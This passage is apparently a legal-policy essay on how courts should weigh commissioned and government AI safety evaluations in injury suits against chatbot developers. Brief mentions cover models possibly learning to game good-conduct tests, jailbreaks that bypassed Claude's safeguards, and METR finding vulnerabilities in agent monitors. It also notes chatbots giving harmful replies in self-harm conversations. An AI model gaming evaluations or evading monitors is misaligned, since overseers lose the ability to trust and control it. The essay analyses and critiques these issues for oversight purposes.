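Evaluators with more access also tend to be less independent. Researchers with no ties to the developer usually see only what a customer sees, so they can count harmful replies but can't inspect the safeguards. To see more, they need the developer's permission, which they then risk losing.

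### Why official findings reach the jury more easily

The hearsay rule applies to official reports as well as to a company's own, but Rule 803(8) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for public records. In civil cases, the exception covers factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the other side shows that the source or circumstances make them untrustworthy.

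The Supreme Court decided what "factual findings" covers in *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy flight instructor and her student died when their training plane crashed. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, arguing that the engine had lost power. The manufacturer blamed the pilots. A Navy investigator wrote in a report that pilot error was the most probable cause but that an engine fault was possible. The jury found for the manufacturer. The appeals court ordered a new trial, partly because its own precedent excluded an investigator's conclusions and opinions from the exception, according to the case summary on Justia.

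Appeals courts had long disagreed about whether the exception covers conclusions and opinions as well as facts, Justice William Brennan noted in his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces. He held that it does, provided they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. He saw no reliable way to separate fact from opinion. The ruling helps anyone who wants to use an official AI evaluation, because the useful part is normally a judgement, such as that a model's safeguards are easy to get around, rather than the log of prompts behind that judgement.

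The committee that drafted the rule had suggested four things for judges to weigh when someone disputes trustworthiness, and Brennan repeated them:

- how promptly the investigation took place;
- the investigator's skill and experience;
- whether the agency held a hearing;
- whether the investigator had a motive to slant the findings, the concern behind *Palmer v. Hoffman*.

The list is not exhaustive. Its last item serves much the same purpose as Kozinski's independence factor, but the burden of proof is different. A developer must prove to the judge that a hired tester's testimony is reliable, whereas if it offers a government report, the family must prove that the report is unreliable.

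The family may find that hard in some courts. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, an advocacy group, once proposed that the federal rule-makers amend Rule 803(8). It complained of decisions that barred judges from considering bias, accuracy or the reliability of the method when they ruled on trustworthiness. In courts that take that view, a judge could admit an official test despite weaknesses that would keep a private one out of evidence.

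Another drawback is that the government's testers need not appear, so the jury may hear their conclusion without hearing anyone question them. The family can ask the 520-prompt tester on the stand which prompts counsel supplied, but it can't question the government's testers if only their report is in evidence.

The public-records exception covers an agency's own findings, so a developer can't turn its own test into a public record by submitting it to an agency. The findings must also come from an investigation authorized by law. A government institute that tests a model under a voluntary agreement with the developer may or may not meet that requirement.

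California's courts, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, apply a narrower exception. Section 1280 of the Evidence Code covers a public employee's record of an act, condition or event, made at or near the time, if its sources and method indicate that it is trustworthy. The section has no wording about the findings of an investigation. A lawyer there who wants the jury to hear an institute's conclusions would do better to call an expert who can defend them.

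### What the law makes developers test and report

The European Union's AI Act imposes the widest duties. They apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, carry out and document adversarial testing (in effect, red teaming), and report serious incidents without undue delay. The duties began in August 2025, but for models already on sale at that point, such as GPT-4o, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

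The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer for breaking them, for giving misleading answers to a formal request for information, or for refusing access to a model. Its AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, while few other government testers can require developers to give them access.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that gives the details. Developers who sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They may skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for an evaluator and can't find one.

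In the United States, California and New York have passed the main state laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also disclose how involved outside evaluators were, but the law does not require them to use any. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

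| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Testing | Evaluation and adversarial testing | Published framework and summaries of risk assessments | Published safety framework |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the code, with two exceptions | Developer discloses any it used | No compulsory audit |
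| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws would produce little evidence about a death like Adam Raine's. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its list of reportable incidents adds a few others, such as injuries from a developer's loss of control over a model. One user's suicide after months of conversation doesn't fit any of them easily. The European definition is broader and includes an incident that leads, even indirectly, to one person's death. The code gives developers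 ten days to report such an incident.

Where a duty does apply, it improves the evidence because the developer must produce the report whether or not anyone sues, which gives the work a purpose outside the courtroom. SB 53 also sets a modest fine for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. But the developer still chooses the prompts, the scoring and the amount of effort, so a result filed under SB 53 is best understood as the developer's own test.

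SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a family may not see them until it sues and asks the developer for its copy in discovery.

Meeting a legal or technical standard does not settle a claim for injury. Article 40 of the AI Act presumes that a developer who follows the EU's harmonised standards has met the requirements those standards cover, but the presumption applies only to compliance with the Act. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American decisions and found that courts almost never treat compliance as conclusive. Courts look at what a party offers the standard to prove, whether it addresses the risk that caused the harm, and whether it reflects what people knew at the time. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter court mostly through experts who cite them. On that view, a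 developer that passed every test a standard required could still lose a case over an injury caused by a danger the standard doesn't mention.

### A test by two governments' institutes

In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published one of the first government tests of a commercial model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had let them examine before its release. The institutes chose to test the model's biological, cyber and software-development abilities and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's rules.

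The finding on safeguards is more credible because neither institute was defending a lawsuit and Anthropic would not have chosen to advertise it. But the institutes described their results as preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They also tested by agreement, since the British institute has no statutory power to demand a model. A developer that disliked a government's findings could be slower to offer its next model, although doing so would hurt it politically.

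Government institutes therefore also depend on developers for access, as private auditors do. Their dependence is probably weaker, because their budgets do not rely on any one developer's goodwill and their ministers can propose a law if a developer stops cooperating.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, doesn't fit any column of the first table because developers give it access but do not pay it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators of this kind in the company, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have access comparable to an employee's and can publish their findings without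 a veto.

Anthropic's terms still let it require redactions, but only within categories fixed in advance. These include customers' data, information covered by attorney-client privilege, and details of how its models are built (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

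The category for privileged material would matter most in a lawsuit. If Anthropic's lawyers investigated an incident, METR could not publish their advice even if it had read it. The lawyers might well prefer not to show METR the advice at all, since sharing legal advice with outsiders can forfeit the privilege.

METR's first large report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the October categories. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold secrets that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

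In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An auditor that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out the point about the threshold.

The redactions still weaken the report as evidence. Readers would have little need to trust METR if they could inspect the data, but because they can't, they must rely on METR's judgement and on its account of what is missing. Doubts about METR's independence are therefore most damaging in this situation.

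Legislators have had the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text, and the company declined on commercial grounds. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied that commercial grounds were no reason to refuse the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one within a week.

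A family suing an AI developer in the United States would be in a stronger position than the committee. Commercial sensitivity is not a privilege, and judges routinely order companies to give trade secrets to the other side's lawyers and experts, who must keep them confidential. If the family showed that the redacted passages bear on its claim, its expert could check the parts of METR's reasoning that the public can't see.

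### From confidential pilots to publication without a veto

Evaluators had weaker terms until recently. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* it asked people not to call that work an audit or meaningful oversight. A lawyer who cited it as an independent audit of GPT-4 would be contradicting METR itself.

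Some later contracts required METR to submit reports to the company for approval. METR dropped that condition in a pilot with several developers in early 2026, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR had agreed not to disclose the withdrawal.

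Under the arithmetic for hidden campaigns, a developer's right to leave an evaluation when the findings are bad doesn't weaken a clean report, provided the developer deals with only one evaluator. Suppose a strong evaluator finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A clean report still has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, because the right to leave doesn't change how often an unsafe system gets a clean report. But the public loses the bad reports, and can learn little from their absence if it never knew which companies had joined.

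A clean report is weaker evidence when the developer can try several evaluators. If it can approach three in turn, drop those that find harm, and publish a clean result from any of them, the ratio rises to 0.27, as it does for the best of three red-team campaigns. A court should therefore ask how many outside evaluators the developer engaged, including those who published nothing.

### What outside evaluators depend on

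Financial dependence is the easiest kind to check, and METR shows little of it. METR states that it relies on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies, and can't take gifts made by or at the direction of employees of the leading ones. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. However, METR uses large amounts of free access to companies' models, which it would otherwise have to buy.

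An auditor paid by the developer has more to lose from an unfavourable finding. More than 100 researchers and others asked that evaluators accept no payment that depends on their findings and do no other significant business with the developer, in an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups (*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, 2026). These terms would allow an ordinary fixed fee. An auditor on a fixed fee can't earn more by finding nothing, but it may hope for another contract.

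Access is harder for evaluators to secure than money. In a sharply critical essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Anthropic published its terms a month later, but a promise not to veto one report doesn't oblige the company to invite its evaluators back for the next. The open letter calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't withdraw its supervisor's legal powers.

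METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify some of METR's staff. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told her that he joined after the investigation had finished.

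Existing disclosure rules miss some conflicts of interest. The checklist in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers whether an evaluator currently works for the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that it overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded "No". Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, but anyone who read only the checklist would have missed it.

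Another of his examples is closer to the lawsuits over ChatGPT. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, published a report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. One co-author had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card. These ties don't show that the report is wrong, but the jury ought to know about them if either side offers the report at a trial.

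Some ties may bias evaluators against a developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces much of the evaluators' funding to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement with many members who fear that AI could destroy humanity. He treats this funding as part of the evaluators' entanglement with the industry. But donors who fear AI do not obviously want favourable results, and an evaluator who shares their fears may be quicker to see danger. A competitor's investment in an evaluator creates a similar problem. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its assessors in November 2026, had taken investment from Anthropic in 2025. Whether Anthropic still holds a stake in Goodfire, or has any influence over it, is not public.

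The discount should therefore depend on which finding the evaluator's interests favour. A developer that offers an evaluator's clean report should expect questions about job offers and future access. If a family offers an alarming report from the same evaluator, the developer can fairly ask about the evaluator's donors.

Nobody has measured how much any of these ties changes an evaluator's findings, but a small effect would matter. Suppose the strong evaluator wants to be invited back, and so reports harm in 70% of unsafe systems instead of 90%, with no change for safe ones. The likelihood ratio of a clean report rises from 0.11 to 0.33. After a clean report, a juror who began at even odds would put the probability that the system is unsafe at 25%, compared with 10% if the evaluator were impartial. That is slightly worse than the effect of hiding two unfavourable campaigns out of three. These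 rates are illustrative, but they show why a court can't assume that an outside evaluator's clean report is worth more than a well-run test by the developer's own staff.

There is some evidence against a large effect. METR's list of publications includes two three-week exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies and said so publicly. However, both companies benefit from learning about such vulnerabilities, so these reports are weaker evidence that METR would publish unwelcome findings than a report that exposed a company to damages would be.

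AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well placed to judge what models can do. That is a reasonable defence of hiring them. But the Bendectin plaintiffs might have defended their experts in the same way, and Kozinski still wanted evidence from sources other than the witnesses themselves.

### Whether the test answers the question in the case

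Even a completely independent evaluation can be irrelevant to a case. The two institutes' report on Claude covered biology, hacking, software and safeguards against misuse. If a family sues after a relative's suicide, a clean result on hacking is little evidence about whether the chatbot encourages self-harm, because that result is about as likely if it does as if it doesn't.

Much of the best-funded outside testing has this limitation because the evaluators have chosen to study other problems. METR's work concerns loss of control over AI, and the laws in California and New York concern catastrophes. These are reasonable priorities for a regulator with limited staff, but a developer would mislead a jury by presenting good results on them as evidence that its product was safe to talk to. Transluce's study of mental health conversations addresses a question much closer to what the San Francisco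 juries will have to decide. A defence evaluation may be closer still, since the developer's lawyers know exactly which conduct is in dispute and can commission a test for it.

The best argument for hearing commissioned work at all is that questions arising only from the facts of a case may go unexamined unless one of the parties pays to have them studied.

An evaluator's independence also doesn't make up for the lack of a settled method. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raised questions about both the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, writes more bluntly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on tests of a model's good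 conduct, but training may just have taught the model to do well on those tests. She worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can support.

If she is right, a METR employee who testified about loss of control could struggle to satisfy the Supreme Court's factors on error rates and accepted standards, no matter who had paid for the work. Counting harmful replies in conversations about self-harm is easier, because clinicians can judge the replies, even if they don't always agree.

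An outside review has gaps even when the developer cooperates fully. For METR's earlier assessment, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave the reviewers a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the results of internal tests. The reviewers' examination of Anthropic's argument is useful, but a jury should not mistake it for an outsider's own test of the model.

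### When the agency is preparing a case

Government evaluators are most independent when they aren't working on a lawsuit. If an agency sues a developer, the tests it runs for the suit are made for litigation, just as the developer's are. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI will need experts too. If those experts began work after the states had decided to sue, the independence factor applies to them as it does to the firm with the 520 prompts, even if they are public employees.

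Rule 803(8) gives such an agency only limited help. Courts do not ordinarily accept the allegations in a complaint as findings. In *Smith v. Isuzu Motors* (1998), a suit over a vehicle rollover, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of memos by staff at the car safety regulator because the memos expressed the staff's views and not the agency's. A test report by one investigator in an attorney general's office would face the same objection. If the agency offered a finished report against the company it was suing, the factor that the drafters took from *Palmer* would give the judge a direct reason to examine the motive behind the report.

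Officials don't receive the damages, so their interest differs from an injured family's. But most state attorneys general are elected, and a well-known AI company is an attractive defendant. An investigator who tries many conversations and puts the worst one in the complaint produces the same slanted sample as a private plaintiff who does so.

An agency may study an industry first and sue one of its members later, so the date it opened its file doesn't settle whether its findings are independent of the litigation. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, using its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Findings from such a study would have a good claim to independence even if the commission later sued one of the seven, and a much stronger claim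 than tests its lawyers ordered after they had picked a target.

A developer may also want to rely on an agency that investigated and took no action. Agencies drop investigations for many reasons, including lack of staff and a change of political leadership, so inaction may not show that the product was safe, even though an agency hoping to bring a case had no reason to go easy on the developer. Agencies also seldom publish what they tested. When the Federal Trade Commission closes an investigation by letter, it usually warns that the decision does not mean no violation occurred. Unless the agency releases its results, a jury cannot tell whether the chatbot passed the agency's tests or the agency never finished testing it.

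## How a commissioned evaluation can earn full weight

A developer whose evaluation fails the independence factor can still take Kozinski's second route and prove by other means that the test is sound. If the developer succeeds, the evaluation deserves full weight, meaning the weight it would deserve if someone with no stake in the case had run it. That may still be very little if the test was small or aimed at the wrong conduct.

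*Daubert II* requires "objective, verifiable evidence". In a footnote, Kozinski explained that the evidence must show that the expert "has both chosen a reliable scientific method and followed it faithfully". A testing firm can usually defend its choice of method by citing published red-teaming methods. Proving that it followed the method is harder, because a discarded run or a late change of prompts doesn't show in the finished report. Kozinski suggested that the Bendectin families' statisticians might validate their reanalyses by explaining why they had used only some of the available data. A tester who reports 520 prompts should likewise have to explain why it chose those prompts from the ones available.

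### Fixing the test in advance

The developer should keep a copy of the exact system it tested and a record of the settings. The product's name is not enough to identify the system, because engineers can change a chatbot's hidden instructions, safety filters, memory of past conversations or the randomness of its replies without renaming it. With the copy and the settings, the family can check whether the developer tested the version their relative used and can repeat the test, although this does not correct for badly chosen prompts.

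A dated plan, filed with someone outside the company before testing starts, stops the developer from adjusting the prompts or scoring once results come in. The plan should also specify when testing ends and which replies count. Stopping early is harmless in itself. If a firm plans 2,000 prompts but stops after 520 clean replies, those replies are as informative as if it had planned 520 from the start.

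The main danger is that a firm can restart its test after a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 1% of prompts, and the firm resets its count after each one. Each attempt has only a 0.5% chance of reaching 520 harmless replies in a row, but the firm will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. On average it needs (1 − 0.99^520)/(0.01 × 0.99^520), or about 18,500 prompts, which is not many for an automated test. The firm could then truthfully report 520 consecutive prompts with no harmful reply.

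A plan fixed in advance can still be weak, especially if counsel wrote the prompts. The positive control that Kaur recommends addresses this weakness by checking whether testers can find harm in models known to be unsafe. If they can't, their failure to find it in the developer's model is little evidence that the model is safe. With only a few control models, though, the testers' success rate remains very uncertain. If they find the harm in nine out of ten, their measured rate is 90%, but their true rate could plausibly be as low as 61% (the lower limit at 95% confidence).

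### Disclosing every run and letting the family repeat them

If the developer discloses every run, including those by consulting firms it never meant to call as witnesses, the jury doesn't have to guess how many bad results were left out. The discovery rules seldom require this much disclosure, but a developer that keeps the consultants' results secret has no objective evidence that the clean result was the only one.

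AI companies want this information from their opponents. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Wang for the prompts and outputs behind an exhibit in the New York Times's complaint that showed ChatGPT copying the newspaper's articles. It also asked to question a consultant who had worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). A company that makes such a request will find it awkward to refuse a family the same kind of material.

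Lawyers can also lose this safeguard by accident, because the two sides often agree early in a case to shield their experts' working materials from disclosure. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a case in which the plaintiff objected to an order to disclose an expert's AI prompts, arguing in part that such an agreement expressly protected them. A family's lawyers should exclude test prompts and outputs from any such agreement.

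Someone also has to check that the disclosure is complete. If the firm tested the chatbot through the developer's servers, the server records should list every prompt from the firm's accounts. The checker can then count the prompts without relying on the firm's word, but still has to trust the developer's records.

Letting the family rerun the test is a stronger check. Their expert can confirm the reported replies and also try the long conversations the firm left out. But the expert may have to work on the developer's machines, which has caused trouble before. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. One of them lost the newspapers' programs and search results, after the Times had spent over 150 hours gathering the evidence.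 The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the machines had been handled. A court that orders reruns should therefore decide who keeps the backups.

The two sides could instead agree on a protocol before either knows the result. Each might supply 260 of the 520 prompts, with a scoring rule they both accept. The developer then no longer controls the design alone, and neither side can easily call the test unfair afterwards. If the family has no capable expert at that stage, it may agree to a test that misses the problem.

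### Peer review and the TrueAllele disputes

Peer review is mainly useful for checking the choice of method. It can also catch mistakes in analysis, and Kozinski thought it might have exposed arithmetical errors by experts in other Bendectin cases. Peer review is much weaker evidence that testers followed the method, since reviewers rarely watch the work or see what the testers left out.

Kozinski's third footnote left open the problem of a method validated mostly by its own developer. Courts have disagreed about one such method, TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused to give a criminal defendant the program's source code. The court thought expert testimony and peer-reviewed studies were enough for the defendant to assess its reliability. Much of that evidence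 came from the program's developer, Dr Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies before the court, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. Cen and colleagues explain that it is circular to rely on a developer's own studies when refusing the access someone needs to challenge them. The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a program based on the same method. An audit of FST's code had found an undocumented step that excluded some weakly informative data and tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

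*Pickett* is better reasoned than *Chubbs*, but fewer courts have ruled the same way. Cen and colleagues found 24 disputes over TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. However, *Chubbs* is an unpublished opinion, which California's court rules generally bar lawyers from citing in other cases. It also concerned source code, whereas a family that only wants to send prompts to a chatbot is asking for much less access.

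### When a language model scores the replies

Red-team tests can produce more replies than people can read, so testers often have another language model score them. Litigants in San Francisco are now disputing whether an expert can rely on such scores. Authors are suing Databricks, a data and AI company, and MosaicML, an AI developer, over the use of pirated books. The defendants argue that someone does not become an expert by prompting ChatGPT and repeating its answers about whether a model memorised works, according to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026). The authors reply that their expert easily clears a low bar and that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude him (Mealey's *Authors* (2026)).

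Judge Charles Breyer has yet to rule on motions to exclude two experts, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. He will hear the motions on 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). The court had planned the hearing for 30 October, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World also records.

Both sides overstate their case. The paper's "low bar" is hard to reconcile with *Engilis*, in which the Ninth Circuit rejected any presumption in favour of admission. But a rule against model-scored tests would also exclude much of what developers publish, including OpenAI's own scores for sensitive conversations. A better question is whether anyone has measured the scoring model's mistakes.

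Kaur's limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, calculated after all 520 replies were scored harmless, holds only if the scorer never misses a harmful reply. If it catches 80% of them, the limit rises to 0.72%, and if it catches half, to 1.15%.

To measure how often the scorer misses harmful replies, the testers can slip in replies that clinicians have already judged harmful and count how many it catches. This is better than having a clinician reread a few replies. If five of the 520 replies were harmful and the scorer missed them all, a random sample of 50 would contain none of the five about 60% of the time. The testers should check the scorer before they see the results, or they could keep changing scorers until one clears every reply.

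### Experts who don't know who hired them

Robertson, who argued that lawyers can pick a favourable expert at the first attempt, proposes hiding the client's identity from the expert. An intermediary chooses a qualified expert and pays them to review the case, without revealing which side requested the review. That side then sees the opinion and decides whether to use it.

Robertson and David Yokum tested how jurors respond to this in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (2012). They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged medical malpractice trial in which either one side's expert or neither side's was blinded. Jurors found blinded experts more credible, and having one roughly doubled a side's odds of winning, which would raise a 46% chance to about 63%. This is evidence that blinding persuades jurors, not that blinded experts are right more often. But the experiment by Murrie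 and colleagues gives some reason to expect that blinding also improves the evidence, since their experts' scores shifted once they believed they were working for one side.

Scoring is the easiest part of an AI evaluation to blind, because clinicians can judge replies without knowing who ordered the test. Red teamers may guess that a developer is in court, but they need not know which side commissioned the work. An intermediary could also give them several unlabelled models, including some known to be unsafe, which would provide the positive control. The main remaining weakness is that the developer could withhold an unfavourable opinion and ask for another. To prevent that, the intermediary would have to report how many experts it had supplied.

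A court-appointed expert has no client. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Kozinski cited as a resource for disputed science, lets a judge appoint an expert at a party's request or on the court's own initiative. Both sides may question the expert and still call their own witnesses. In a civil case, the parties pay the expert in shares the judge sets. California judges have a similar power under section 730 of the Evidence Code.

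In the 1990s a federal judge overseeing lawsuits about silicone breast implants used Rule 706 to appoint four scientists, who found no good evidence that implants caused the diseases in dispute. Few judges have followed that example. An appointed expert can be wrong, and a jury may defer too readily to someone the judge chose. In a chatbot case, the expert would still need the developer's cooperation or a court order to run the model.

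### When only the developer can test the model

A developer can object that all of this is unrealistic because it may be the only party able to run the version at issue. If the court heavily discounts its tests, there may be no evidence left about how that version behaves. Cen and colleagues confirm much of the premise. Developers update and withdraw models, claim trade secrecy over their internal workings, and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Outsiders may also lack the computing power and software tools for testing.

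But a clean result from a weak test campaign barely changes the probability that a system is unsafe, even if it is the only evidence the jury has. A lack of evidence also favours the developer, because the family has to prove its case. A developer that controls access to the model may win simply because nobody else could test it. The objection is therefore a good argument for ordering the developer to give others access, but it gives little reason to trust the developer.

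The difficulty is that the family may have to justify its request with information it can get only through access. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22 and propose a three-part test for judges:

1. **Need.** The judge asks whether the requesting party can already prove its claim, and whether it could do so with everything the other side has. The request goes ahead only if the answers are no and yes.
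2. **Proportion.** The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by the risk to the party that would provide it. That ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim.
3. **Alternatives.** The party holding the evidence may offer a safer substitute if it is as useful for proving the point and has no worse a ratio of benefit to risk.

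A family suing over self-harm would probably need to send prompts to the version of the model their relative used, with the same settings and stored history. They wouldn't ordinarily need the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its replies. If the developer feared a leak, it could offer supervised testing on its own premises. It could even refuse access and let the jury draw an unfavourable inference.

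The proportion step is imprecise because judges have no obvious unit for comparing a family's benefit with the risk to a trade secret. A ratio can also favour requests that are too small. If the minimum access has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 1, a broader request with a benefit of 50 and a risk of 10 fails, although its benefit exceeds its risk by 40 rather than 9. The test is still useful because it starts from what the family must prove, so a developer can't end the argument just by calling the model confidential.

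Courts have ordered access on a large scale in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI. By June 2025 the court had told OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's outputs even when users deleted their chats. In November Judge Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In December OpenAI (2025) objected to three orders on the logs, but Judge Stein upheld the production in January 2026. Under a protective order, only the Times's lawyers and expert analysts may see the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

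Logs like these could partly replace a test of a withdrawn model, because they record the old version's replies to real users. They can also reveal rare harms that 520 prompts would almost certainly miss. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a harmful reply, 20 million conversations would contain about 200 such replies. But conversations about suicide are more private than most, and what people write can identify them even after their names are deleted. A judge might order a smaller sample and have an independent expert read it.

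Such access would also let plaintiffs check a developer's figures instead of arguing about who paid for them. In September 2026, OpenAI based its factual case in the copyright litigation on how rarely its models reproduce text, relying partly on a search by its own expert (PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*). In a family's case, a developer might similarly claim that harmful replies are rare, and an expert with the logs could count them.

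An access order still depends on the developer being honest about what it holds. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data, though this is not a court finding.

Courts can also make the shortage of experts worse. Artists suing Stability AI and other image-generator companies wanted Ben Zhao, a computer scientist, to examine the defendants' confidential material. A magistrate judge barred him because his work made him a "functional competitor", according to *Artists' Expert Can't View Some Material In Stability AI Row* (Konnath, 2025). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the bar in place in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025). Trade secrets need protection, but if judges exclude many experts on this ground, few outsiders will be able to check developers' tests. In that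 case, a court-appointed expert would be particularly useful.

Sometimes no one else can test the model because the developer deleted it before having any reason to expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it. If the deletion was innocent, the court should hear evidence of the developer's old tests and give them whatever weight their design supports. A developer that keeps the model but refuses to let anyone else test it deserves much less sympathy.

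### The 520 prompts, with and without safeguards

The table describes two ways the firm in the 520-prompt example could have done its work.

| | No safeguards | Most safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The one on sale when the firm was hired | The one the relative used, preserved with its settings |
| Prompts | Single questions written by counsel | Half from each side, including long conversations, fixed in advance |
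| Scoring | The firm's staff, with no written rule | Clinicians who don't know who ordered the test, using an agreed rule |
| Other runs | Not disclosed | All disclosed and checked against server records |
| Positive control | None | Testers found the harm in nine of ten models known to be unsafe |
| Family's access | Refused | Supervised reruns |

Without safeguards, the developer can offer little on the second route except the firm's assurances. A federal judge should hold a hearing if the family challenges the method, and could let the developer produce the missing records. If it can't, the judge would have good grounds to exclude the testimony under Rule 702, because nothing shows that the prompts were sufficient data or that the firm scored the replies reliably. A more lenient judge might admit a narrow statement that this version gave no harmful reply to these prompts, but should not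 let the tester call the chatbot safe.

A San Francisco judge would apply *Sargon* instead. The family could argue that experts don't reasonably rely on prompts a client's lawyers wrote, and that any opinion about the older version is speculation. If the judge rejected both arguments, the jury would decide how much weight to give the test.

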